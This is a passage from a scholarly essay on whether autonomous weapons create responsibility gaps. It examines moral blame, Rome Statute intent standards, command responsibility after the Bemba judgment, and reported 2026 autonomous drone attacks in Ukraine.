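Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps to apologise.

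On Himmelreich's account, the commander of the anti-tank system is responsible for exposing everyone on that road to the risk it posed, but it is less clear that anyone is responsible for the attack on the convoy itself. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would be. A pilot who deliberately bombed the convoy, for example, would be responsible for bombing it.

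He replies that the killer can still be responsible for his victim's death, because the killer controlled the risk. That is persuasive when one of two people is certain to die, but much less so when a commander accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken attack after taking every reasonable precaution. She has to answer for her decision, but she doesn't deserve the blame a pilot would for the same deaths.

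Many philosophers would hold her responsible for the attack itself. Some believe in moral luck, the idea that a person's responsibility can depend on results beyond her control. They might say that a drunk driver who kills a child is guiltier than one who happens to get home safely. Himmelreich doesn't rely on this idea, so that his argument also works for people who think responsibility requires control.

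Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, traces responsibility to the person who starts the machine. He imagines a fully automated car factory that starts only when someone presses a button. If the factory builds the car in the blueprint, the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute and build a different car. Calderonio denies that they decided to do this, since they were only running a program that allowed them to adapt.

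The example helps to show that the robots are not responsible, but it doesn't show that the person who presses the button is. Pressing the button makes that person a cause of what follows, which is not enough to make them deserve blame. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold them fully responsible for a harmful result they could neither foresee nor control.

### Foreseeing some error and foreseeing this one

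Blame also depends on what a person could have known. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) states the usual condition that a person is not morally responsible for an outcome she could not have foreseen. But the same event can be foreseeable under one description and unforeseeable under another. The commander of the anti-tank system could foresee that it would sometimes attack the wrong vehicle, but we can suppose she could not foresee that it would come to treat night columns as armour.

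An artillery officer who knows roughly how far shells stray can keep his fire away from houses, and he does not need to foresee which house a stray shell would hit. Knowing a type of error is useful if a commander can work out from it what precautions to take. The commander would not have known to keep the system away from roads that aid convoys use at night if she had been warned only that it sometimes makes mistakes. But she would have had a good reason to recall it if someone had warned her that it was still learning and that nobody had tested it since March.

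If she knew that the system was still learning, she is to blame for relying on a weapon whose behaviour she could not know. Her ignorance of the particular error is then part of what she did wrong. If the supplier had assured her that the learning was switched off, the supplier is to blame. She escapes blame only if she reasonably believed that the tests covered the system as changed by its learning.

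Devitt proposes a procedure that would make such beliefs easier to check. Patients can write an advance care directive, which sets out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deploying a weapon, a commander could similarly write an "advance control directive" that authorises it to take certain actions. She would first watch the system in simulations, slowed down if it acts too fast for people to follow. The directive would record what she had considered and accepted. Devitt leaves open whether these systems can behave predictably enough, and a directive could hardly authorise an attack that nobody had imagined.

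### What a guilty soldier adds

Suppose that a well-trained soldier with a clean record shoots prisoners out of revenge. The soldier deserves blame for the killings, but his commander does not, because she had ordered him to protect the prisoners and had no reason to doubt him. Now suppose that an autonomous weapon system had killed the prisoners instead, after equally good testing and clear instructions. The commander has behaved just as well, so she is still not to blame, and there is no soldier to blame either.

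Sparrow's argument depends on the combatant analogy failing in one respect. He argues that a machine could act independently enough to excuse its commander, as a soldier sometimes does, but that the machine, unlike the soldier, cannot be held responsible. He finds the same combination in child soldiers.

Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, considers this combination incoherent because if a weapon makes genuine decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it does not, they are really the decisions of the people who designed and approved it. But the combination is not obviously incoherent. A dog that bites a visitor has in some sense acted by itself, yet nobody thinks that the dog is morally responsible or that its owner decided on the bite. The dog's independence is not enough to excuse the owner, however, who escapes blame only if they had no reason to expect a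 bite and took proper care.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that there is no responsibility gap, because soldiers have never carried all the blame. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with comrades, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. At a mental health screening, he had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman thinks Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him on duty, and would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone.

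The example shows that one person's guilt does not reduce another's. Green's superiors are no less guilty because he is guilty too, so removing the soldier from the story would not reduce their guilt either. A commander who ignores clear warnings about a machine is as culpable as one who ignores them about a man. However, there were many warnings about Green, and the hard cases are those with no warnings.

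Schieman says a commander using a machine with known limits has a duty to restrict where and when it operates. He cites the Captor, an American naval mine from the late 1970s that listened underwater for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. The mine could do nothing else, and the navy exercised its responsibility by choosing where and when to lay it. Choosing such restrictions would be harder for a versatile system whose limits appear only when it fails.

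Sparrow concluded that autonomous weapons are unfair either to their victims, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officers who have to answer for things they did not control. Schieman accepts the unfairness to officers with "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose to reduce the unfairness by having a person of sufficiently high standing consent to "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A defence minister might, for example, promise to explain every wrongful death in public and to resign if there were too many. That would give victims' families someone to turn to, and it might make the minister more careful about approving weapons. But agreeing to bear the consequences of an act does not make a person guilty of it, just as a mother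 who offers to go to prison for her son is not guilty of his crime.

### Programmers, reviewers and tolerable failure

Sparrow gives two reasons to excuse programmers who were not negligent. First, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. Second, if the weapon learns from experience, holding the programmers responsible for its choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

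The comparison with parents understates the programmers' responsibility. Parents cannot decide in advance whether their child will go on learning after leaving home, but engineers can decide this about a weapon. They also decide what the system learns from and how much worse it should count attacking a civilian than missing a fighter. In one of Matthias's own examples, the designers of a system for diagnosing lung cancer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. No programmer chose which patients would get a false alarm, but someone chose that balance of errors and can explain why.

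Several people usually contribute to a failure. Himmelreich notes that Marcus Schulzke, among others, has suggested that responsibility for autonomous weapons may be shared. In the convoy case, an engineer left the learning switched on, reviewers approved the system without limiting how long it could operate between tests, and a staff officer failed to pass on the convoy's route. Each made a fairly small mistake, and together these mistakes killed the drivers. Sharing the blame is reasonable if each of them did something wrong, but if they all took proper care, there is no blame to share.

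Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept that an autonomous weapon may kill someone without anybody being responsible, but argue that this need not make the weapon impermissible. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers build to a required level of reliability called the tolerance level. This level takes account of the cost of building and the danger of collapse. If the bridge can carry vehicles of up to five tons and collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money from better uses.

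For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets the required standard. Suppose an anti-malarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, regulators have to look at everyone who took the drug to tell whether it exceeds that limit. The manufacturer may owe that patient compensation without having done anything blameworthy.

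Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities set the tolerance level, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only in the conditions that the level was set for. If any of them fails to do their duty, they are to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the level allows, say, one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants, and everyone has done their duty, some civilians will die and nobody will be to blame.

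Allowing this may seem monstrous, because the civilians never agreed to the risk and the soldiers who stay at home get most of the benefit. Simpson and Müller take the objection seriously and use imaginary policies for a population of 20 million to show when an unequal risk is unfair.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
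| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people put in greater danger | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Everyone safer, some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths saves more lives than an equal reduction, but it is objectionable because it makes one million people five times less safe than before for the sake of the rest. The last policy is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could be like the last policy. They set two conditions: the weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

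In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow criticises this kind of comparison. Nobody could justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. It also does not help much if the civilians say they would prefer the machines, since the alternative they are offered is an attack by frightened, badly trained troops. He also argues that armies will be more willing to go to war if they can fight without risking their own soldiers.

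The last of these points is the strongest objection to Simpson and Müller's argument. They compare a war fought with machines to the same war fought by people. But if the government would not have fought without the machines, civilians would have lived in peace, and the weapons have made them much less safe. The point about negligence is less convincing, because an army that sends out human soldiers also knows that some of them will make mistakes, and most people do not think this alone makes every war negligent. Simpson and Müller's conditions do require reliable measurements of the risks to civilians from both machines and human soldiers on the same kind of mission.

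### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Sparrow argues for several reasons that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and why it was done. A rule such as distinction can guide conduct only if it is clear whose conduct it governs.

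Sparrow objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties they cause. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for a death. Showing that a weapon typically leaves nobody responsible is much harder than showing that it sometimes does. If the anti-tank system destroys two hundred tanks and one aid convoy, its commander is responsible for the two hundred attacks she sent it to carry out. The convoy might be one of the regrettable accidents that Sparrow accepts.

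Sparrow's argument also uses "responsible" in two senses, which seems to me its most serious flaw. A sniper who lawfully kills an enemy is responsible for the death in that he can be asked to explain it, but he is not to blame. So the requirement for a just war must be that someone is answerable for each death, because no lawful killing would meet a requirement that someone be to blame. But a commander can be answerable for a weapon's attacks without having controlled each one, as the rescue leader is answerable for the ranger's death. Sparrow needs "responsible" to mean answerable for his requirement to be plausible, but he excuses the commander by taking it to mean blameworthy.

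After the massacre of the surrendering soldiers, the commander can explain why she sent the aircraft, but she may still be unable to explain why it bombed them. If a pilot had bombed them, the soldiers' relatives could at least have demanded his reasons.

Philosophers have since divided the responsibility gap into four. There is a culpability gap when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, a moral accountability gap when the people involved cannot explain to those affected why it happened, and a public accountability gap when officials cannot explain it to the public. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, arises before any harm occurs, when people do not know their duties to prevent it or cannot meet them.

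The attack on the convoy could leave all four responsibility gaps, but they need different remedies. Armies can do most about active responsibility, by giving a named person the duty to retest a learning system and the power to withdraw it. Records of what the system detected and how its software had changed would help commanders and ministers explain an attack, though a record of a neural network's parameters may not reveal why it selected a target. Even if everyone did their duty and the records were complete, there may be no one to blame for the drivers' deaths, as with some deaths from well-aimed artillery.

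## Criminal liability of the people who use and build the weapon

A person can deserve blame for a death without having committed a crime. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a prohibited act connected with an armed conflict, the mental state (mens rea) that the crime requires and, for some crimes, a particular harm caused by the act. Under the Rome Statute, an officer who deliberately fires at a marked ambulance commits a war crime even if he misses. The Yugoslavia tribunal, by contrast, convicted people of attacking civilians only if the attack had killed or seriously injured someone.

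Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to destroy military lorries on a road behind enemy lines. The drone destroys a civilian ambulance with a large red cross on its roof, killing the driver and a patient. The officer's guilt depends almost entirely on what he wanted and knew when he launched the drone.

### What the officer wanted and knew

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it, or if he "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges of the International Criminal Court have read these words to require virtual certainty that the consequence will occur. In the 2009 decision in the case against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, they held that awareness of a risk is not enough.

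Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal judges who tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general in the siege of Sarajevo, held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence, which is carelessness about a risk that a person should have noticed.

The two standards lead to different results for the ambulance:

| What the officer wanted or knew | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal's standard |
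|---|---|---|
| He wanted ambulances destroyed and chose a road beside a field hospital | Guilty | Guilty |
| He wanted only lorries, but knew that the drone attacked every vehicle and that ambulances were on the road | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| He knew that the flight had a one in ten chance of destroying an ambulance | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified |
| He did not know the risk, because he had not read the test report | Not guilty | Not guilty |
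| The drone had passed thorough tests and failed in a way nobody could have foreseen | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The officer who knew that the drone would hit everything is probably guilty under the Rome Statute, but this is uncertain because the crime is "intentionally directing attacks" at medical transport. He was nearly certain that the drone would hit an ambulance, but in the ordinary sense of the word he "directed" the attack at lorries. Some lawyers think near certainty is enough, as Article 30 suggests, while others think he must have aimed at the ambulance. Even on the stricter view, a prosecutor could charge him with a disproportionate attack. That crime requires knowledge that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, which would be easy to prove if there were hardly any lorries on the road.

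Many real cases will probably resemble that of the officer who knew of a one in ten risk, because test reports usually contain error rates rather than certainties. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, his guilt depends on what he hoped to gain from the attack. The risk is hard to defend if the target was a few lorries full of rations, and easier to defend if the lorries were carrying chemical shells to the front.

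Repeated flights make his position under the Rome Statute less clear. If each flight has an independent one in ten chance of destroying an ambulance, the chance that fifty flights will all spare the ambulances is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. An officer who orders all fifty is virtually certain that at least one ambulance will be destroyed, although before any single flight he was only aware of a risk. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, in which case the officer would escape conviction. A court could instead treat the fifty flights as one attack. This seems the better approach when one person orders them all knowing that each has the same error rate, since otherwise he could avoid conviction by dividing a near-certain killing into small risks.

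The officer who never read the report made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, such a mistake excludes guilt if it means he lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Judges may still disbelieve him, especially if colleagues had talked about the problem for weeks. His position would also be weaker if he had left the report unopened because he suspected what was in it. Some national courts treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Article 30 does not mention it.

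His own state may have stricter laws. Many countries punish negligent killing, and armies can try an officer for neglecting his duties. If the enemy captured him, it probably could not prosecute him under its ordinary homicide law, because he has a combatant's right to fight.

The careless officer and the officer whose drone failed unforeseeably therefore both fall into the criminal responsibility gap, and under the Rome Statute the reckless officer probably does too. Of the three, only the officer whose drone failed unforeseeably also escapes moral blame. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that the law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm. In a 2021 article on the crime of attacking civilians, she had examined the problem that the word "intentionally" may exclude users who knowingly take a risk.

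### Who acts when the weapon strikes

Criminal law punishes people for what they do, but the officer was doing nothing when the drone picked out the ambulance, and may have been asleep. The international lawyer Paola Gaeta asked in the title of a 2023 article who acts when autonomous weapons strike.

The simplest answer is that the officer acted when he launched the drone. A person who posts a bomb commits a crime by posting it, even though the explosion comes two days later and the postman chose the route. In many legal systems, another person's free and informed choice can break the causal link between an act and its result. A drone is not a person, so its selection of a target does not break that link.

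Ohlin argues that the officer would not escape liability even if a sophisticated system were enough of an agent for the strike to be its act and not his, as someone who takes the combatant analogy seriously might claim. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, the court rejected the idea that he was a cog in a machine and held that he had propelled it. The German lawyer Claus Roxin drew on the case for a theory that someone who controls an organisation and commits crimes through it is a perpetrator and not just an accomplice. Under an older rule, a person could commit a crime through someone else only if that other person was innocent, such as a child or someone he had deceived. International criminal law has dropped this restriction. If the drone is only a thing, the officer used it as he would use a gun, but he could still have committed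 the crime through it even if it were somehow a guilty agent.

The Rome Statute refers to committing a crime "through another person", so a court would have to stretch the text to cover a machine that was an agent but not a person. More importantly, Eichmann knew what his organisation was doing. An officer who does not know that his drone will attack an ambulance is not using it for that purpose, even if he fully controls the launch. Ohlin's argument establishes that the officer acted, but a prosecutor must still prove what he intended.

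Timing causes a further difficulty because the officer must have the guilty state of mind when he acts. Suppose he launches the drone at noon, with good reason to think there are only lorries on the road. At twenty past twelve the drone's camera shows it turning towards the ambulance. He could press a button to call it off, but he watches and does nothing.

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the officer had to cancel the attack once it became apparent that the target was not military or had special protection. In another article, from 2023, Bo considered whether a person can be criminally responsible for failing to stop an autonomous weapon. In general, someone commits a crime by omission only if he had a legal duty to act and was able to. The officer had both the duty and the ability, and by then he also knew what he had not known at noon. His failure to press the button may therefore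 be a crime even though launching the drone was not.

There are two obstacles to convicting an operator for failing to act. First, the Rome Statute's drafters considered a general rule on omissions but left it out, so lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court could convict him on this basis. The Statute does have a separate rule on superiors who fail to control their subordinates. Second, the operator must have had time to act. Someone who has three seconds to spot a red cross in a grainy picture can hardly have ignored it knowingly.

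If the drone has no radio link, the officer cannot stop it after launch and so cannot commit a crime by failing to. This gives an officer who fears prosecution a reason to cut the link. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the launch of a drone that nobody could recall as evidence of recklessness, but only where recklessness is enough to convict.

### Lesser crimes for recklessness and negligence

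Ohlin expects many of these cases to involve reckless commanders. He considers international criminal law badly equipped for them because it has no equivalent of manslaughter. National courts can convict a person who kills recklessly of a lesser crime than murder, but an international court must either acquit the officer who knew of the one in ten risk or convict him of the same crime as the officer who was hunting ambulances.

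Neither result is satisfactory. An acquittal treats the destruction of the ambulance as an accident, although the officer knowingly risked other people's lives. A conviction breaches the principle of fair labelling, which requires the name of a crime to reflect what the offender did wrong. Ohlin proposes grading liability, so that reckless deployment would be a crime, but a less serious one than a deliberate attack. Judges would then also have less reason to stretch the word "intentionally" to avoid an acquittal.

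Some people would also punish the officer who never opened the test report. Critics object that this breaks the rule of no punishment without guilt. The careless officer did not choose to endanger anyone, since he did not know of the danger. Calling him a war criminal puts him in the same category as people who massacre prisoners. The prospect of prison also can't influence a decision he doesn't realise he is making.

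The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to this kind of objection that people can be guilty of failing to think as well as of choosing to do wrong, provided they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. A signalman who forgets a train because he is playing cards did not choose the crash, but he could have paid attention to the line. Similarly, the officer could have read the report, and the threat of punishment might well have made him read it, even though it could not have made him weigh a risk he had never heard of.

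I find this reply convincing for the decision to deploy a weapon, but less so for decisions under fire. An officer usually has days to study a new drone before he uses it, whereas an infantryman who mistakes a camera for a gun may have had half a second to decide. A crime of negligence could therefore cover only gross failures in preparation, with a lower penalty and a name that does not suggest an intended attack.

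Hart's reply does not support punishing the officer whose drone failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The officer had no opportunity to avoid the error, so convicting him would break the rule against punishing the innocent. No reform of mens rea could fairly close that part of the gap.

### Programmers and weapon reviewers

Engineers influence the result long before an officer launches the weapon. Bo describes control over such weapons as spread among many people, including programmers and the workers who label the training pictures. If a worker labelled pictures of ambulances as "lorry", perhaps years before the war and on another continent, that worker contributed to the drone's mistake.

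A programmer who does this on purpose is in roughly the same position as the officer who wanted ambulances destroyed. He may have committed the crime through an innocent person, because the officer who launched the drone didn't know what was in it. The Rome Statute expressly covers crimes committed through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. A prosecutor would still have to connect the programmer's work with an armed conflict, which could be difficult if he did it in peacetime.

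A programmer is more likely to know what the customer intends and supply the software anyway. There is a precedent from 1946, when a British military court tried three men from the firm that had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner and his deputy after finding that they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the supply. The Yugoslavia tribunal likewise convicted people who had knowingly given substantial help to a crime. The Rome Statute is narrower because it requires an individual helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A programmer who cares only about being paid might not meet that requirement, although another provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends.

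Assisting an act is a crime only if the act itself is a crime. If the officer honestly believed that the drone could recognise a red cross, he committed no war crime, and a programmer who carelessly gave him that belief did not assist one. The dead driver's family could blame the officer, the programmer and, if they were careless too, the labellers, but none of them could be prosecuted under international law.

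The same is true of weapon reviewers. Suppose test results show that the drone cannot tell an ambulance from a lorry, but a reviewer approves it without restrictions because the army is in a hurry. If he has seen the results and knows that officers will use the drone on roads full of ambulances, he has helped them to do so. If he merely overlooked the results, he has committed no war crime. Corn's proposal on procurement officials would change this, because it does not depend on what the official knew.

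The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons. The text that governmental experts prepared for the November 2026 meeting in Geneva would not have changed companies' legal position. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticised the text for giving no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

### The drone attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

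When Bo wrote, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system. News organisations reported two attacks in Ukraine in 2026 that give some idea of what a prosecutor would have to prove.

On June 10, New Scientist published an account of a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones to the front to search for and attack targets without any connection to an operator. Nobody could watch through their cameras. "Everything it sees will be killed", the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit a truck and that the dead included "a couple of soldiers".

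People therefore chose the area and the time of the attack, and the drones selected the soldiers and the truck. This account depends heavily on Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in making his products sound effective. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account and that Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, also presents it as a manufacturer's claim.

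If the account is accurate, the deaths were probably not a war crime, because existing law treats enemy soldiers as lawful targets even when a machine selects them. The soldiers would have been unlawful targets if they were surrendering or badly wounded, but without video there may be no way to find out. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave few operator logs or recordings, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

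Suppose an ambulance had driven into the area. A user who has said that the drones kill everything they see could not claim that its destruction surprised him. He would be guilty, or nearly so, if he knew ambulances were there, and reckless if he knew they might well be. In this respect a crude weapon leaves a smaller gap in criminal liability than a sophisticated one, because a user whose drone recognises nine ambulances out of ten has a much better excuse when it destroys the tenth.

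The other attack took place in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, published on August 24. Operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, and in the last part of the flight it was to select a target by itself, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get past a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

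The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly good, but most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that the group of about six was not transmitting radio signals, and that a small Nvidia computer held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code for recognising targets. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters two other drones from the attack, but the published photographs did not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

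The machine played a smaller part in these deaths than the headlines suggested. People chose the city and the petrol station, and the drone was supposed to select only which object at the station to hit. The deaths occurred because it failed to steer round a building, which could also happen with an ordinary cruise missile. By Crootof's test of how specific the human choice was, the drone is close to the border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

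Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But a prosecutor would not need to prove that they had a particular victim in mind. If the operators knew that the petrol station served only civilian drivers, they intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object. That is a war crime under the Rome Statute whether or not anybody dies. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants on similar charges for Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network.

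The case would be harder if the station was supplying army vehicles and so was a lawful target. The prosecutor would then have to show that the operators knew the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The operators must have expected exploding propane tanks to endanger anyone nearby, but they may not have been certain that people would be there. The drone also exploded in the wrong place. Ukraine told reporters that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so by July the operators may well have known how often they crashed. That knowledge would be good evidence of recklessness but might not satisfy Article 30.

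The recovered code could be more useful against the people who wrote it. It contains the categories of object they trained the drone to attack, so they could hardly claim the drone had learned to look for propane tanks by accident. They might still say they expected the army to use it against military fuel depots. A prosecutor would need the order for the software, or test footage of petrol stations, to rebut that.

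## Whether a commander answers for the weapon as for a subordinate

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior of a war crime he neither ordered nor wanted. The court must find that people under his control committed the crime and that he failed to prevent or punish it when he should have. If an autonomous weapon system is like a soldier, the officer who sends it out might be liable on the same terms. Lawyers have used the combatant analogy mainly in this way.

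War crimes tribunals developed the doctrine of command responsibility after the Second World War. In 1945, a US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had murdered civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from many of his units, so he neither knew of the killings nor could have stopped them. Later courts have looked more closely at what a commander knew and was able to do.

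### The three elements

Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove three things about a military commander:

1. He was the superior of the people who committed the crime and had effective control over them.
2. He knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
3. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress the crime, or to submit the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

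Much of the doctrine's appeal comes from its "should have known" standard. An officer who never opened a test report usually escapes conviction for committing a war crime himself, but as a superior he can be guilty through negligence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) recounts that judges in the Bemba case held in 2009 that a commander must actively find out what his troops are doing. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals were more lenient and asked whether the commander had information that should have alerted him.

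The crime must also occur "as a result of" the commander's failure to control his forces properly, although a failure to punish cannot cause a crime that is already over. Some judges have required a high probability that the crime would not have happened if the commander had done his duty, while others have denied that the prosecutor must prove any causal link.

### Effective control in the Bemba judgment

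Bemba's militia crossed from Congo into the Central African Republic in 2002 and murdered, raped and robbed civilians there. The trial judges convicted Bemba in March 2016 as the militia's commander. They defined effective control as the practical means to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the proper authorities. Strong influence over the troops is not enough. The judges listed ten signs of effective control, and most of them have at least a rough counterpart for an autonomous drone.

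| Sign that a commander has effective control | Nearest counterpart for a drone |
|---|---|
| His official position and actual tasks | The same |
| Power to order forces to fight | Launching the drone and setting its mission |
| Ability to make sure that forces follow orders | Testing and monitoring |
| Power to move units or change the command structure | Assigning the drone to another unit |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | Replacing or removing the drone, and investigating its failures |
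| Authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them | The same |
| Access to and control over the means of war, such as weapons | The drone is itself one of these means |
| Control over finances | None |
| Ability to represent the forces in negotiations | None |
| Public standing as a representative of the ideology that the forces share | None |

The judges also listed signs that a commander lacks control: another authority has exclusive power over the forces, the forces ignore his orders, the chain of command is weak, or intermediaries prevent him from exercising command.

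In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba, mainly because the trial judges had wrongly assessed what he could reasonably have done from another country. The appeal judges did not replace the list, which remains the usual starting point for arguments about machines.

### The case for extending the doctrine

Buchan and Tsagourias wrote about autonomous cyber weapons, such as malware that selects which networks to attack, but most of their reasoning applies equally to drones. They argue that an autonomous weapon, like a soldier, makes its own decisions within a system of orders, supervision and correction. Its commander can restrict it to certain targets, places and times, watch what it does, change its instructions and withdraw it. He does this through technical means, whereas he controls soldiers through personal authority and institutions.

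They distinguish a weapon's mistake from disobedience. A weapon that attacks a civilian network it has classified as military has carried out its order after processing the information wrongly, so the mistake does not prove that the commander had lost control. They accept that he has no effective control over a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside its orders. His control is also doubtful if he cannot communicate with the weapon. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, ran on a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not communicate with it after its release.

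On this account, a commander cannot excuse himself by saying that he does not understand software. He should have known of the danger if the weapon had confused civilian and military networks in an exercise, if technical reports had described the defect, or if he had failed to install an available update that would have helped the weapon tell the networks apart. He need not foresee every reaction of a system that learns. But a reasonable commander, on this view, would not release a weapon into surroundings where he could not control it or reliably predict what it would do, or where nobody had tested it.

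A commander may be able to meet the duty to repress crimes even when there is no one to punish. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the Bemba judges also defined "repress" as "restrain" and "hold back". A commander could restrain a weapon by having programmers correct its code or by taking it out of service. If he could not reach a weapon on an enemy network, he might even have to warn the enemy about it.

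They have two answers to the objection that a machine has no mens rea. The first is that the weapon may have it, since it can register its circumstances and calculate that its target will be destroyed. This would not help with an ordinary targeting error. A drone that classifies an ambulance as a lorry calculates that a lorry will be destroyed, so even if it had a mind, it would not know that it was attacking an ambulance.

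They prefer to treat the "crime" in command responsibility as just the wrongful act. A commander has to step in before any court examines anyone's state of mind, and he need not know which of his subordinates are responsible. They also see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, not for his subordinates' crimes.

This version of the doctrine is least useful for the most autonomous weapons. The faster a weapon acts, the more it learns and the less contact it has with its commander, the harder it is to prove effective control. Yet the direct users of these weapons are the most likely to lack intent. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that highly autonomous weapons pose serious difficulties for the doctrine.

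Other writers would modify it. Spadaro counts the law professors Peter Margulies and Neha Jain among them. Margulies connects command responsibility with his idea of "dynamic diligence". As West summarises his proposal, the unit would have to monitor the system and test it regularly, and people would have to be able to interpret its choice of targets. The commander's fault would then be poor supervision, which a court can examine without deciding what knowledge to attribute to the machine. According to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Jain's chapter, in the same 2016 book as Corn's, reviews existing legal doctrines on people who direct others to do wrong and considers how they might apply to autonomous weapons.

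Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, extend the doctrine to many more people. They write about decision-support systems, especially Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza. They call such systems "digital subordinates". A commander would have to "train" the software by making sure that engineers had designed and tested it to comply with the law, monitor it, and stop it if necessary. Any discipline would apply to people rather than the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders, because each has authority over some stage of the system's work.

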